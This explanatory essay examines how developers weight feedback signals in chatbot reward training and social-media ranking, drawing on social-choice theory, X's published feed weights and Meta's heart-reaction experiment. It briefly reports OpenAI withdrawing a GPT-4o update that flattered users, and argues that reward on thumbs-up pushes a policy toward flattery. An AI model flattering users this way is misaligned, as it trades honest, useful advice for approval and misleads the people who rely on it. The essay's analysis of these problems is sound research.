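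Results depend on which reward weights are sampled during training. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness but badly for humor against helpfulness, where more extreme weights did better. MAESTRO therefore shifts sampling as training proceeds toward the weights on which the policy currently gets the lowest reward.

With the full weight on helpfulness, the trained model answered "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" by listing deer, ducks and other game. At equal weights, it added advice to check local laws and get a license. With the full weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The untrained model's answers barely changed when it was given the same instructions. Training took about 9 GPU hours on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, compared with about 19 for Rewarded Soups and 102 for eleven separate policies.

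The percentages are nominal weights, so "80% harmless" may not give harmlessness 80 percent of the influence. MAESTRO also trains on a weighted sum for every setting, so no setting would favor the balanced answer, with scores of 0.45 and 0.45, over both lopsided ones.

Other methods leave the model unchanged and steer it while it writes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this approach to trade off reward against cost. In *MATO* (2026), users describe their objectives, such as explaining concepts for a beginner, in plain language and give each one a weight.

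With any of these methods, the developer still decides which signals users can adjust and how far. If the weight on harmlessness can go down to zero, a user can switch that signal off. To prevent this, the developer has to set a minimum weight above zero, which overrides the choice of any user who wanted a lower one.

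## Whether choosing weights is choosing values

When a developer decides that users may not switch off a harmlessness signal, the value judgment is easy to see. Most weights look more like technical settings, but a short argument suggests that they settle the same kind of question:

1. Feedback signals sometimes rank two responses differently.
2. A single reward has to rank those responses anyway, or score them as equal.
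3. The signals don't contain an exchange rate between them.
4. Whoever fixes the exchange rate therefore decides which signal gives way.

In the medication example, users prefer the agreeable answer and the safety model scores the candid one higher, but training needs a single score for each answer. Giving both answers the same score is still a decision, because training would then not favor the candid one.

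The claim about exchange rates is the most open to dispute. A million thumbs ratings can show how often users like agreeable answers, and a million safety labels can show how often those answers break a rule. Neither dataset shows how much approval it is worth losing to prevent one violation, so that information has to come from somewhere else. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees of recommendation platforms usually choose the weights, using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgment.

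A developer who leaves every weight at 1 may never have thought about the tradeoff, but the policy will still trade one signal for another one for one. Treating the choice of weights as a value judgment doesn't make all weights equally defensible, since people can make value judgments with good or bad information.

### The decisions behind a set of weights

Developers must choose which signals to record before they can set an exchange rate between them. A signal that nobody records has a weight of zero, and tuning cannot change that. If a chatbot's developer logs hearts and safety labels but never learns whether the advice worked, the reward can reflect the advice's success only as far as those signals correlate with it.

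The developer also decides whose reactions to record. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit rule for combining the contractors' preferences, not society's. Some of the people affected can't give feedback at all. If a chatbot drafts a harsh email, for example, the sender can give the draft a thumbs-up, but the recipient can't rate it.

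Even a recorded reaction may not deserve to count. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow compared disliking factory smoke on one's own land with disliking the religion of people on another continent. Both are formally preferences, but deciding which of them is relevant, he wrote, "is itself a value judgment." A report button on a social network raises the same problem, because some people use it against harassment and others use it against opinions they don't want anyone to read.

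The time horizon can also determine which response scores higher. Suppose a language tutor can praise a student's sentence or correct it. Praise gets an approval score of 1 today and nothing later, while the correction gets 0.6 today and another 0.5 a month later, when the student notices the improvement. The correction scores higher overall only if approval in a month counts for more than 80 percent as much as approval today.

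Users disagree with one another. One person can give a heart to an answer that another gives a thumbs-down, and the reward has to combine the two. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem, called social choice, for much longer than machine learning researchers have.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three users rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can reproduce these majority preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

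Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better. The modern version of his theorem has five conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

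With three or more options, no rule satisfies all five. The case of two people shows why. Suppose the first ranks the options x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, x. They disagree about x and y. If the group sides with the first person, it puts x above y. Both people prefer y to z, so the group also puts y above z, and therefore x above z. The group has now sided with the first person on x and z too. By independence, it must do so whenever they disagree about x and z in that way. Repeating the step with other rankings extends the first person's power to every pair. The group could instead declare a tie whenever the two disagree, but then x would tie with both y and z, although both people prefer y to z.

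Arrow described his conditions as value judgments that people could question, and many have questioned independence. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls independence an unfortunate idea and argues that economists were wrong to treat the theorem as a disturbing paradox. Another way to avoid the theorem's result is to collect more than rankings. If people grade options on a shared scale, such as "good," "acceptable" and "poor," ranking the options by their median grade satisfies versions of all five conditions. But this requires each grade to mean roughly the same thing to everyone.

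Numerical scores don't solve the problem by themselves. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to allow them and found that the impossibility remains unless the scores are comparable between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. Researchers have also applied the framework to decisions with several criteria, with criteria in place of people. Applied this way, Sen's finding supports the claim about exchange rates. A thumbs-up model and a safety model both produce numbers, but someone has to decide how those numbers compare before they can determine an acceptable overall ranking.

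The analogy has limits. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for weighing criteria needn't cope with every possible ranking. The objection is probably weaker for a reward formula, which must handle every pattern of scores that millions of prompts produce, although Arrow's framework varies the rankings of a fixed set of options. The ban on dictators also makes less sense for signals. Some developers would want a strict order that puts safety first, which makes safety a dictator in Arrow's sense.

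### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, got a positive result by assuming more. He began with people's preferences over gambles, which reveal how strongly they feel. Suppose someone prefers a coin flip between A′ and B to a coin flip between B′ and A. If $U$ is the number that represents this person's preferences, known as a utility, then

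$$\tfrac12 U(A') + \tfrac12 U(B) > \tfrac12 U(B') + \tfrac12 U(A)$$

which rearranges to $U(A') - U(A) > U(B') - U(B)$. The person gains more from moving from A to A′ than from moving from B to B′.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, summarize what else the theorem requires. The group's own preferences over gambles must follow the usual rules of expected utility, and the group must be indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

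$$W = \sum_i w_i U_i$$

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights for the weighted sums that developers use, though it might seem to justify those sums. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that some people's votes could count for more than others'. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial person would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group.

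But equal weights mean little until everyone's utility is in the same unit. Doubling all of one person's numbers wouldn't change their choices, but it would double their influence on the sum, just as doubling the thumbs-up scale reversed the ranking in the medication example. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that people compare utility between individuals all the time by imagining having another person's tastes and circumstances, for example when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. They often get these comparisons wrong, especially across cultures, but that doesn't make the comparisons meaningless. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends them and suggests using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a unit.

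Adding up people's welfare requires comparing their gains and losses, whereas favoring the worst-off person requires comparing how well off people are. Similarly, a weighted sum of feedback signals requires comparing changes in the signals, while taking their minimum requires comparing their levels.

A developer may also have reason to reject Harsanyi's condition about indifference. In the earlier example, response P always earned exactly one of two approvals, while response R earned both half the time and neither the other half. If the approvals come from two people, each has a 50 percent chance of being satisfied either way, so both are indifferent and the condition requires the group to be indifferent too. A developer who wants answers that satisfy both people at once would choose R, violating the condition. Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the weighted sum but add limits, such as a cap on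 how much any individual or group can lose, and someone has to choose the cap.

In his 1955 paper, Harsanyi concluded that the weights rest on subjective value judgments unless there is enough factual information about the people involved to make them objective. The same is probably true of the weights in a reward. Good evidence about how often bad medication advice injures people would leave less to the developer's judgment, but the developer would still have to decide how much an injury matters compared with a pleasant conversation.

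### How pooled comparisons treat a strong minority interest

Developers who train one Bradley-Terry model on everybody's comparisons never choose weights for individual people, but the training combines these people's preferences in a particular way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's income, their mood, or the instruction to judge safety instead of helpfulness.

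The team proved that, with enough data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and have little interest in the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The following numbers are invented and assume the two groups' values are comparable. High-income students make up 80 percent of users.

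| Topic of the answer | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 60 | 20 | 52 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 55 | 10 | 46 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 50 | 100 | 60 | 20% |

The Pell Grant answer has the highest average value, but the reward model ranks it last because it loses four out of five comparisons with each of the other answers. The comparisons don't record that most students barely mind hearing about grants while a few need the information badly.

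More data wouldn't help. If the Pell Grant answer were worth only 50 to low-income students, its average would fall to 50 and the essay tips would be the best answer, but every student would still make the same choices. Because the data would be identical, no algorithm that uses only comparisons can identify the best answer in both situations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that the reward model recovers the ranking by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because a few students value grant information far above the average and essay tips far below it.

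Ignoring intensity can help keep a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the reward, but the Borda count still doesn't reliably follow the majority. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a candid answer to an agreeable one. If the data contains only those two answers, the candid one wins. Then a rambling version of the agreeable answer is added, which everyone likes less than the original. The same 60 percent prefer the candid answer to the rambling one, and the other 40 percent prefer both agreeable versions to the candid answer. The candid answer therefore wins an average of 60 percent of its comparisons. The original agreeable answer wins 40 percent against the candid one and 100 percent against the rambling one, an average of 70 percent, so it now ranks first. This violates Arrow's independence condition, and it means that the choice of which answers to compare can work like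 a weight.

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty, since an annotator can help a favorite by ranking its closest rival last. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching costs to feedback so that each person does best by reporting honestly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that following the preferences of one person chosen at random also removes the incentive to lie, and that a single model can reproduce the average effect of this random choice, at least in the limit.

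Developers can choose a different voting rule by changing the loss function, and those who use the standard loss because everyone else does have also chosen a voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) matches several losses to voting rules and lists the conditions each satisfies or violates.

### Learning the weights from data

One reply to the argument is that nobody needs to choose the weights, because an algorithm can estimate them. This is often better than guessing. If the goal is to predict users' answers to a survey a week later, a regression can show that hearts predict them well and clicks hardly at all, so engineers don't have to rely on intuition about clicks.

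But somebody chose the survey as the algorithm's target. Weights fitted to return visits would probably look different. At Twitter, the equivalent choice was to use the "See less often" button as the anchor. Milli and colleagues write that designers using their framework face "a normative question about what the designer values." Learning the weights replaces many small decisions with one large one, which is easier to explain and criticize. When people already agree on the target, little value judgment remains.

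### Correcting for rarity and noise

Engineers may also see weights as statistical corrections. A rare signal needs a larger coefficient to have any effect, and a noisy one deserves a smaller coefficient because its predictions are unreliable. *Choosing the Right Weights* supports part of this view. In its model, a platform ranks two items using several predicted behaviors and wants the item the user values more to come first. Without manipulation by the people who make the content, the best weight on behavior $j$ is

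$$w_j \propto \frac{VF_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the prediction error and $VF_j$, the behavior's value-faithfulness, measures how much more likely the user is to show that behavior toward the more valuable item. Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09, while clicks have 0.1 and 0.01. The weights are then in the ratio 3.3 to 10. Clicks get three times the weight of likes although they are a much poorer guide to value, simply because the platform can predict them more accurately.

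This could easily look like a judgment that clicks matter more, so the reply is right that a weight doesn't directly reveal anyone's priorities. But the formula still depends on what counts as valuable, which Milli and colleagues define as what the user would value on reflection, not an immediate preference. If a designer cared about immediate preferences and the two value-faithfulness figures were swapped, clicks would get 27 times the weight of likes, with the same noise.

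A good definition can have wider benefits. When the team applied its method to data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, the weights that were best for users also reduced misinformation, though the method didn't directly target it. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that what is best for users will always be best for everyone else.

### When the signals mostly agree

A third reply is that weights seldom matter, because most good answers are useful, pleasant and safe at once. If one answer is better on every signal, any positive weights will favor it.

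How seldom depends on the correlation. If the differences between answers on two signals follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the signals disagree about which of two answers is better with probability

$$P(\text{disagree}) = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

If two feedback signals have a correlation of 0.8, they disagree about which response is better in about one pair in five, and at 0.95 in about one in ten. A small change in the weights would affect only some of those pairs, so the exact weights probably don't matter much on most prompts.

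The disagreements are spread unevenly, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, and both together. They tested the models on ordinary requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak |
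|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

On ordinary requests, the combined model did nearly as well as the helpfulness model. On jailbreaks, it preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time, because such answers tend to be more "helpful" than a refusal. Many jailbreaks work by setting the two goals against each other, so attackers look for the cases where the weights matter.

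The team also trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer. Judging answers by the bottom 1 percent of that range, instead of the average, cut the rate of harmful preferences from 32.1 to 13.4 percent in one version without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. This caution is also a way of settling the conflict, since it favors answers that neither group of annotators would strongly dislike.

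### Letting users choose

Letting users set their own weights answers a fair objection to the developer's power. If one person wants blunt feedback on a short story and another wants encouragement, each can get a different answer, and nobody has to decide whose preference is stronger.

The developer still sets the limits and chooses the default, which many users will probably never change. Personalization also needs data, and Park and colleagues note that one person's feedback may be too sparse to train an accurate reward model. Their methods therefore share information across users or group them into clusters. Larger clusters give more reliable estimates but fit each member less well, and a person with unusual needs may end up in a cluster whose reward model doesn't reflect those needs.

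Personal settings don't resolve conflicts between the user and other people, either. A user can reasonably decide how much flattery to accept, but setting the safety weight to zero to get help harassing a neighbor is not a private choice. Personal settings also don't remove conflicts within one person. Someone may ask for honesty when adjusting the settings but then give hearts only to flattering responses, and the developer has to decide which signal to rely on.

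### Values without a common scale

The argument so far assumes that some exchange rate exists, even if people disagree about it. Some philosophers doubt this because they think two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) discuss Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

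Suppose a chatbot can give a novelist with ten rejections a comforting answer or a blunt one, and neither seems better. Fixing a clumsy sentence in the comforting answer improves it, but it still doesn't seem better than the blunt one. No single reward can represent this, because if the two original answers have the same score, the improved one must score higher than both.

Philosophers explain such cases in different ways. Some think one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we don't know which. John Broome and others think the word "better" is vague, in the way that "bald" is, so there may be no definite answer. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par." She thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, although neither was more creative and they weren't equally creative. Wlodek Rabinowicz interprets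 parity to mean that preferring either option is rationally permissible.

The opposing argument is that people's choices imply weights. If a developer picks the candid medication answer, their weight on thumbs-up in that formula must be below 0.58. Picking an agreeable answer to some other prompt might show that it is above 0.4. If the choices are consistent, enough of them will narrow the exchange rate to a small range, even if the developer never writes one down.

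Inconsistent choices are wasteful. Suppose a team gives up 3 points of approval to gain 1 point of safety on cooking questions, but refuses to give up even 1 point of approval for the same gain on medical questions. If a point means the same in both places, the team could accept 1 point less safety on cooking questions, gain 3 points of approval, and give up 1 of them for an extra point of safety on medical questions. Total safety would be unchanged and total approval would be 2 points higher.

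This is a good reason for a developer to look for the exchange rates that existing choices imply, but it doesn't show that a correct rate exists. The argument works only if the developer can rank every pair of answers, which defenders of incommensurability deny. If they are right, a range of weights may be reasonable, say from 0.2 to 0.5 for thumbs-up in the medication example. The candid answer gets the higher reward throughout that range, so the developer doesn't need to settle on a number for that prompt. In the novelist example, reasonable weights could favor either answer. The developer can pick one without pretending that the data determined the choice, or have the chatbot ask which kind of answer the novelist wants.

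## What the weights of social media feeds show

The clearest public record of weights in daily use comes from X, the social network formerly called Twitter. On August 13, 2026, X published the settings behind "For You," the feed that people see when they open the app. For each request, the system gathers a few thousand posts, and a model called Phoenix predicts how the person looking at the feed would react to each one. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a commentary on the code, Phoenix makes about sixty predictions per post, much as a reward model with a separate head for each signal would. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions:

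$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{this viewer takes action } k)$$

The August release included the actual weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news article, listed the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
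| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

### One report and 468 likes

Dividing 234 by 0.5 gives 468, and people soon claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. The day after the release, X's developers added a comment to the code explaining why this is wrong. The formula subtracts nothing for reports that a post has already received. It multiplies each weight by the chance that one particular viewer will take that action, and for a report that chance is usually tiny. An invented post shows the arithmetic:

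| Action | Predicted chance | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 0.4% | 5 | 0.020 |
| Report | 0.01% | −234 | −0.0234 |

The total is 0.0216, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report removes about half of what the like and the reply add. With a report weight of −0.5, the same chance would subtract only 0.00005, and predicted reports would almost never change the order of the feed.

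Past reports can still affect ranking indirectly, because the model learns from them. Antipov writes that a report mainly affects what X recommends to people with similar behavior, and that it counts for ranking only if the person who made it saw the post in their home feed. If a group opens a post from a chat link and reports it together, the reports should therefore have little effect on its ranking, though they could still influence moderation.

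### What the weights correct for and what they favor

X says the weight on reports is large because reports are rare. On average, a viewer is more than 1,000 times as likely to like a post as to report it. The report weight is 468 times the size of the like weight, so the report term subtracts, on average, less than half of what the like term adds.

Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the ranking at all, but their rarity doesn't determine how much they should affect it. A company that considered one report as bad as one like is good would use weights of −0.5 and 0.5, and would accept that reports hardly ever affect the ranking. A company that wanted reports and likes to have the same average influence would have to weight a report more than 1,000 times as heavily as a like. X chose a ratio between these two.

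The ratio still determines how the score trades likes against reports. If a post's predicted chance of a report rises by 0.01 percentage points, its predicted chance of a like has to rise by 4.68 percentage points to keep the same score. If the predictions are accurate, that means one more report and 468 more likes over 10,000 views. People who repeated the claim had the right ratio but applied it to reactions that had already happened.

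For most actions, outsiders can't tell how much of the weight corrects for rarity, because they don't know how often people take the action. Copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like. If people copy links 40 times less often than they like posts, the two signals have equal average influence. If they copy links 400 times less often, copied links have a tenth of the influence of likes. Rarity may not explain the order of the negative weights. Blocking someone seems a stronger reaction than tapping "not interested," yet it has a smaller weight. Perhaps blocks are more common than they seem, or perhaps X thinks a block reveals more about the author than about the post.

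A signal's average influence on the score also differs from its effective weight, which depends on how much the prediction varies between posts. Suppose the predicted chance of a like has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the predicted chance of a report has a standard deviation of 0.01 points. Multiplying these by the signals' weights gives 0.015 for likes and 0.0234 for reports. If the two predictions are uncorrelated, reports account for about 71 percent of their combined variance, even where likes contribute more to the average score.

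Weights can also mislead when signals use different units. The weight on viewing time is only 0.004, but it applies to each predicted second. If the formula uses plain seconds, a predicted ten-second look adds 0.04, more than a 5 percent chance of a like adds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that viewing time's contribution to a real ranking depends on how the model scales its predictions.

### Rules after the sum, and weights that move

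After X adds up a post's score, it applies several more rules. Posts with a negative total rank below every post with a positive one. In the example, doubling the chance of a report to 0.02 percent would lower the total to −0.0018 and move the post into that lower group. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. An author's second post in the feed keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third about 44 percent, so that one account can't fill the screen. These rules also express priorities, such as variety and a preference for followed accounts, that the weights alone don't show.

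X also revises the weights often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, tracks the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Over the same months, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty for "not interested" therefore grew by 29 percent, but it fell from about 86 times the weight on a like to about 79 times. The weight on a report stayed at −234, so its size relative to a like fell from 468 times to about 331 times.

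Even a current list of weights reveals little about what a particular person will see. Arvind Narayanan made this point in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, after Twitter became the first major platform to publish such a formula. The predictions being weighted come from models trained on private data, and people change their behavior in response to the feed, which changes the predictions. For example, the 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but Narayanan warned that their reach could have grown by less or more than that.

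Narayanan also welcomed the apparent absence of viewing time from the 2023 formula, because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share. X now includes viewing time. In October 2026, Elon Musk announced that the company was developing models to better predict how long people view posts and whether they finish reading them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

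### Angry replies and people's own values

A reply counts as much as ten likes in the August formula, but people also reply to posts they hate. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

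Participants also filled in a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers 19 values such as tolerance, humility, hedonism and dominance. The team scored the posts on the same 19 values and compared the scores with each person's answers (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

Posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said the meaningful mismatch was in replies, which made up only 6.8 percent of interactions. Participants mostly engaged through likes and reposts, which brought them more of the same sort of content. The researchers conclude that the algorithm learned disproportionately from replies, so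 people who argued with a post saw more posts like it. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because X carried more right-wing content or because Democrats were more inclined to answer posts they disagreed with.

The weights make this explanation plausible. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists an earlier set, in which a reply was worth 13.5 points and a like 0.5. If 6.8 percent of predicted interactions are replies and the rest are likes, replies supply 66 percent of the weighted total under those weights and 42 percent under the August 2026 weights. Correcting for rarity raises the influence of every reply, including furious ones, because the formula has a single reply term.

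The study was observational, so it didn't test whether changing the reply weight would change the feeds. The data come from the last weeks before a US presidential election, when people probably had more to argue about than usual. Stated values are also an incomplete measure of what people want from a feed. Epstein suspects that many people care about seeing a range of views, which isn't one of the 19 values.

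Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favored replies but said that it no longer did. He called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait, and said that a "15x boost" for replies to friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the published code, the boost is fourfold, because the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original one. The boost is sensible, since a reply to a friend is more likely to be friendly. But the order-of-magnitude figure comes from Bier himself, and the study's data are too old to test it.

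In a related experiment, described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave X users sliders for the 19 values. They used a language model to label the values in each post, then reordered each user's feed to match the slider settings. They compared the new order with X's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.06, so the two feeds put about 53 percent of pairs of posts in the same order. They also found that the engagement feeds favored individualistic values.

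A feed built only on stated values could create value echo chambers, in which people see nothing that challenges them. Epstein described these as "a very scary and dark reality."

### Facebook's reactions and a theory of good weights

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave all of them, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, apparently treating any strong reaction as a sign of a good post. It kept those relative weights until 2018. Milli and colleagues recount in *Choosing the Right Weights* that internal evidence linked the high weight on anger to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality posts.

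Publishers and politicians respond to weights too. After Facebook revised its formula in 2018, a leaked internal document reported that European political parties felt forced to make their messages more negative. Milli, Pierson and Garg therefore include strategy-robustness, which is how hard it is for content producers to manipulate a signal, among the three properties they use to judge signals. The other two are how faithfully a signal shows what users value and how noisy its prediction is. These two determined the best weights when nobody was trying to manipulate the ranking.

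In their model, two producers compete for one user's attention, and the user would value one item more on reflection. Each producer can raise the chance of a behavior without improving the item, for example by writing a clickbait headline to attract clicks. The cost rises with the square of the effort. At equilibrium, both producers put the same effort into behavior $j$:

$$e_j \propto \frac{w_j}{c_j}$$

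where $w_j$ is the behavior's weight and $c_j$ measures how costly it is to manipulate. Doubling one weight relative to the others doubles the relative effort that goes into gaming that behavior. Under X's August weights, producers would put 40 times as much effort into copied links as into likes if both were equally easy to manipulate.

X seems to have had this problem. Mick reports that X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that, according to X's documentation, the ranking ignores predicted replies for posts labeled as reply bait. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

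In the model, both producers make the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and the better item comes first as often as it would without any gaming. The best weights for users therefore don't depend on strategy-robustness. Producers are worse off because they spend effort without ranking any higher, so the best weights for them favor signals that are hard to game. Noise has a less regular effect on producers, because manipulation isn't worth much when the predictions are very noisy and the ranking is mostly luck, or when they are very precise and a little extra effort rarely changes which item ranks first.

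This result depends on both producers facing the same costs. If a newspaper refuses to write clickbait and its rival doesn't, the efforts no longer cancel out, and users may see the worse article first. The model also treats an item's value as fixed, so it can't show the harm done when a political party makes its messages nastier to rank higher.

In the model, rarity alone doesn't justify a large weight for an action, because it shrinks both the difference between posts and the noise in the predictions, and the two effects nearly cancel. Suppose people like the better of two posts on 6 percent of views and the worse one on 4 percent, and report them on 0.005 and 0.015 percent of views, respectively. If the predictions are about as noisy as proportions estimated from the same number of views, their variance is $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the average rate and $n$ the number of views. The best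 weight is the difference between the posts' rates divided by this variance. It is only about 2.4 times as large for reports as for likes, with the opposite sign.

But Milli and colleagues measure user welfare only by how often the better item comes first, which ignores how bad the other item is. X's ratio of 468 makes more sense if a post someone would report is much worse than one they would just scroll past.

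### The test on Facebook links

To test the formula for users, the team used data on about 70 million links that people had shared publicly on Facebook at least 100 times between 2017 and 2022. The data covered likes and five emoji reactions: love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. The team defined value by counting a "love" as 1 and every other reaction as its correlation with "love." They estimated weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links that had at least 100,000 views.

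They compared the weights from their formula with weights based on faithfulness alone and with Facebook's weights, which were 5 for every emoji and 1 for a like. The formula's weights produced the most user value, even though the faithfulness weights would have been the best possible if the predictions had no noise. Allowing for noise moved weight from likes to "wow," so that "love" and "wow" had the highest weights. The formula's weights also reduced misinformation compared with both alternatives, and the top links came from better-quality websites.

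This is good evidence that noise matters when choosing weights, but it doesn't show that "love" measures what people value. The team presents "love" as an illustration and suggests that a platform could use surveys instead. People can also love a false story that flatters their side. The ranking was the same for everyone. The test also replayed old data, so publishers couldn't adapt to the new weights.

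### From ranking posts to training a chatbot

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot's reward. A developer who adds a heart score to a safety score needs to know how often hearts occur and whether the heart model's predictions match that rate. Oversampling inflated the scores of Meta's heart model, so a weight chosen for true probabilities would give hearts roughly a hundred times the intended influence.

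Like replies on social media, follow-up messages to a chatbot are an ambiguous signal. They may mean that the user is interested or that the answer was wrong. In the annotated conversations discussed earlier, most feedback in follow-up messages was negative. A reward that counted every follow-up as a success would favor answers that need correcting. Developers could instead count a follow-up only when it builds on the answer, much as X raises a signal's weight only under certain conditions.

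The theory of gaming applies less well to chatbot training. Producers on a feed are separate from the system that ranks their posts and compete with one another, so their efforts to game it can cancel out. In chatbot training, the policy writes the answers itself, and every update pushes it toward whatever earns reward. No rival offsets this effect, so users are worse off when a signal is easy to game. If flattery is the easiest way to earn a thumbs-up, the policy will probably learn to flatter. A developer therefore has reason to give thumbs-up less weight, even when it is a fairly accurate signal of what users value.

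Mistakes in the weights are also harder to undo for a chatbot than for a feed, because new reward weights change a chatbot's policy only through retraining. X changed its feed's weight on "not interested" four times between August and December, and it can also filter or reorder posts after scoring them.

A feed also has more room for compromise than a chatbot. X typically returns 35 posts at once, so it can place a funny post next to an informative one and let the viewer scroll past either. A chatbot usually gives a single answer, for example when someone asks whether to stop taking their medication.

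## What happened when Meta and OpenAI trained on user reactions

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on thumbs ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Later that year, Meta published an experiment in which it trained the same chatbot three times, changing only the weight on heart reactions, and gave each version to real users. Only Meta disclosed its reward weights.

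### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was clearly positive or negative, common enough to train on, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Hearts are rare, but the chatbot has so many users that the team still collected 100,000 hearted messages for training. The team took the link between hearts and retention, described earlier, as evidence of satisfaction. Thumbs-up had a slightly weaker link with retention.

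If 30 percent of new users normally stay into the second week, a ten-point rise in the first-day heart ratio would correspond to 31.6 percent staying, and the same rise in the thumbs-up ratio would correspond to 31.0 percent. Users who give that many more hearts are unusual, because ten points is a hundred times the average heart ratio.

The regression adjusted for a few differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on their first day, but it couldn't adjust for everything. Someone looking for companionship may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return, even if the hearted messages didn't influence their decision to come back. Comparing retention between the three versions of the chatbot would have been a better test, but the paper reports how many hearts each version received and not how many users it retained.

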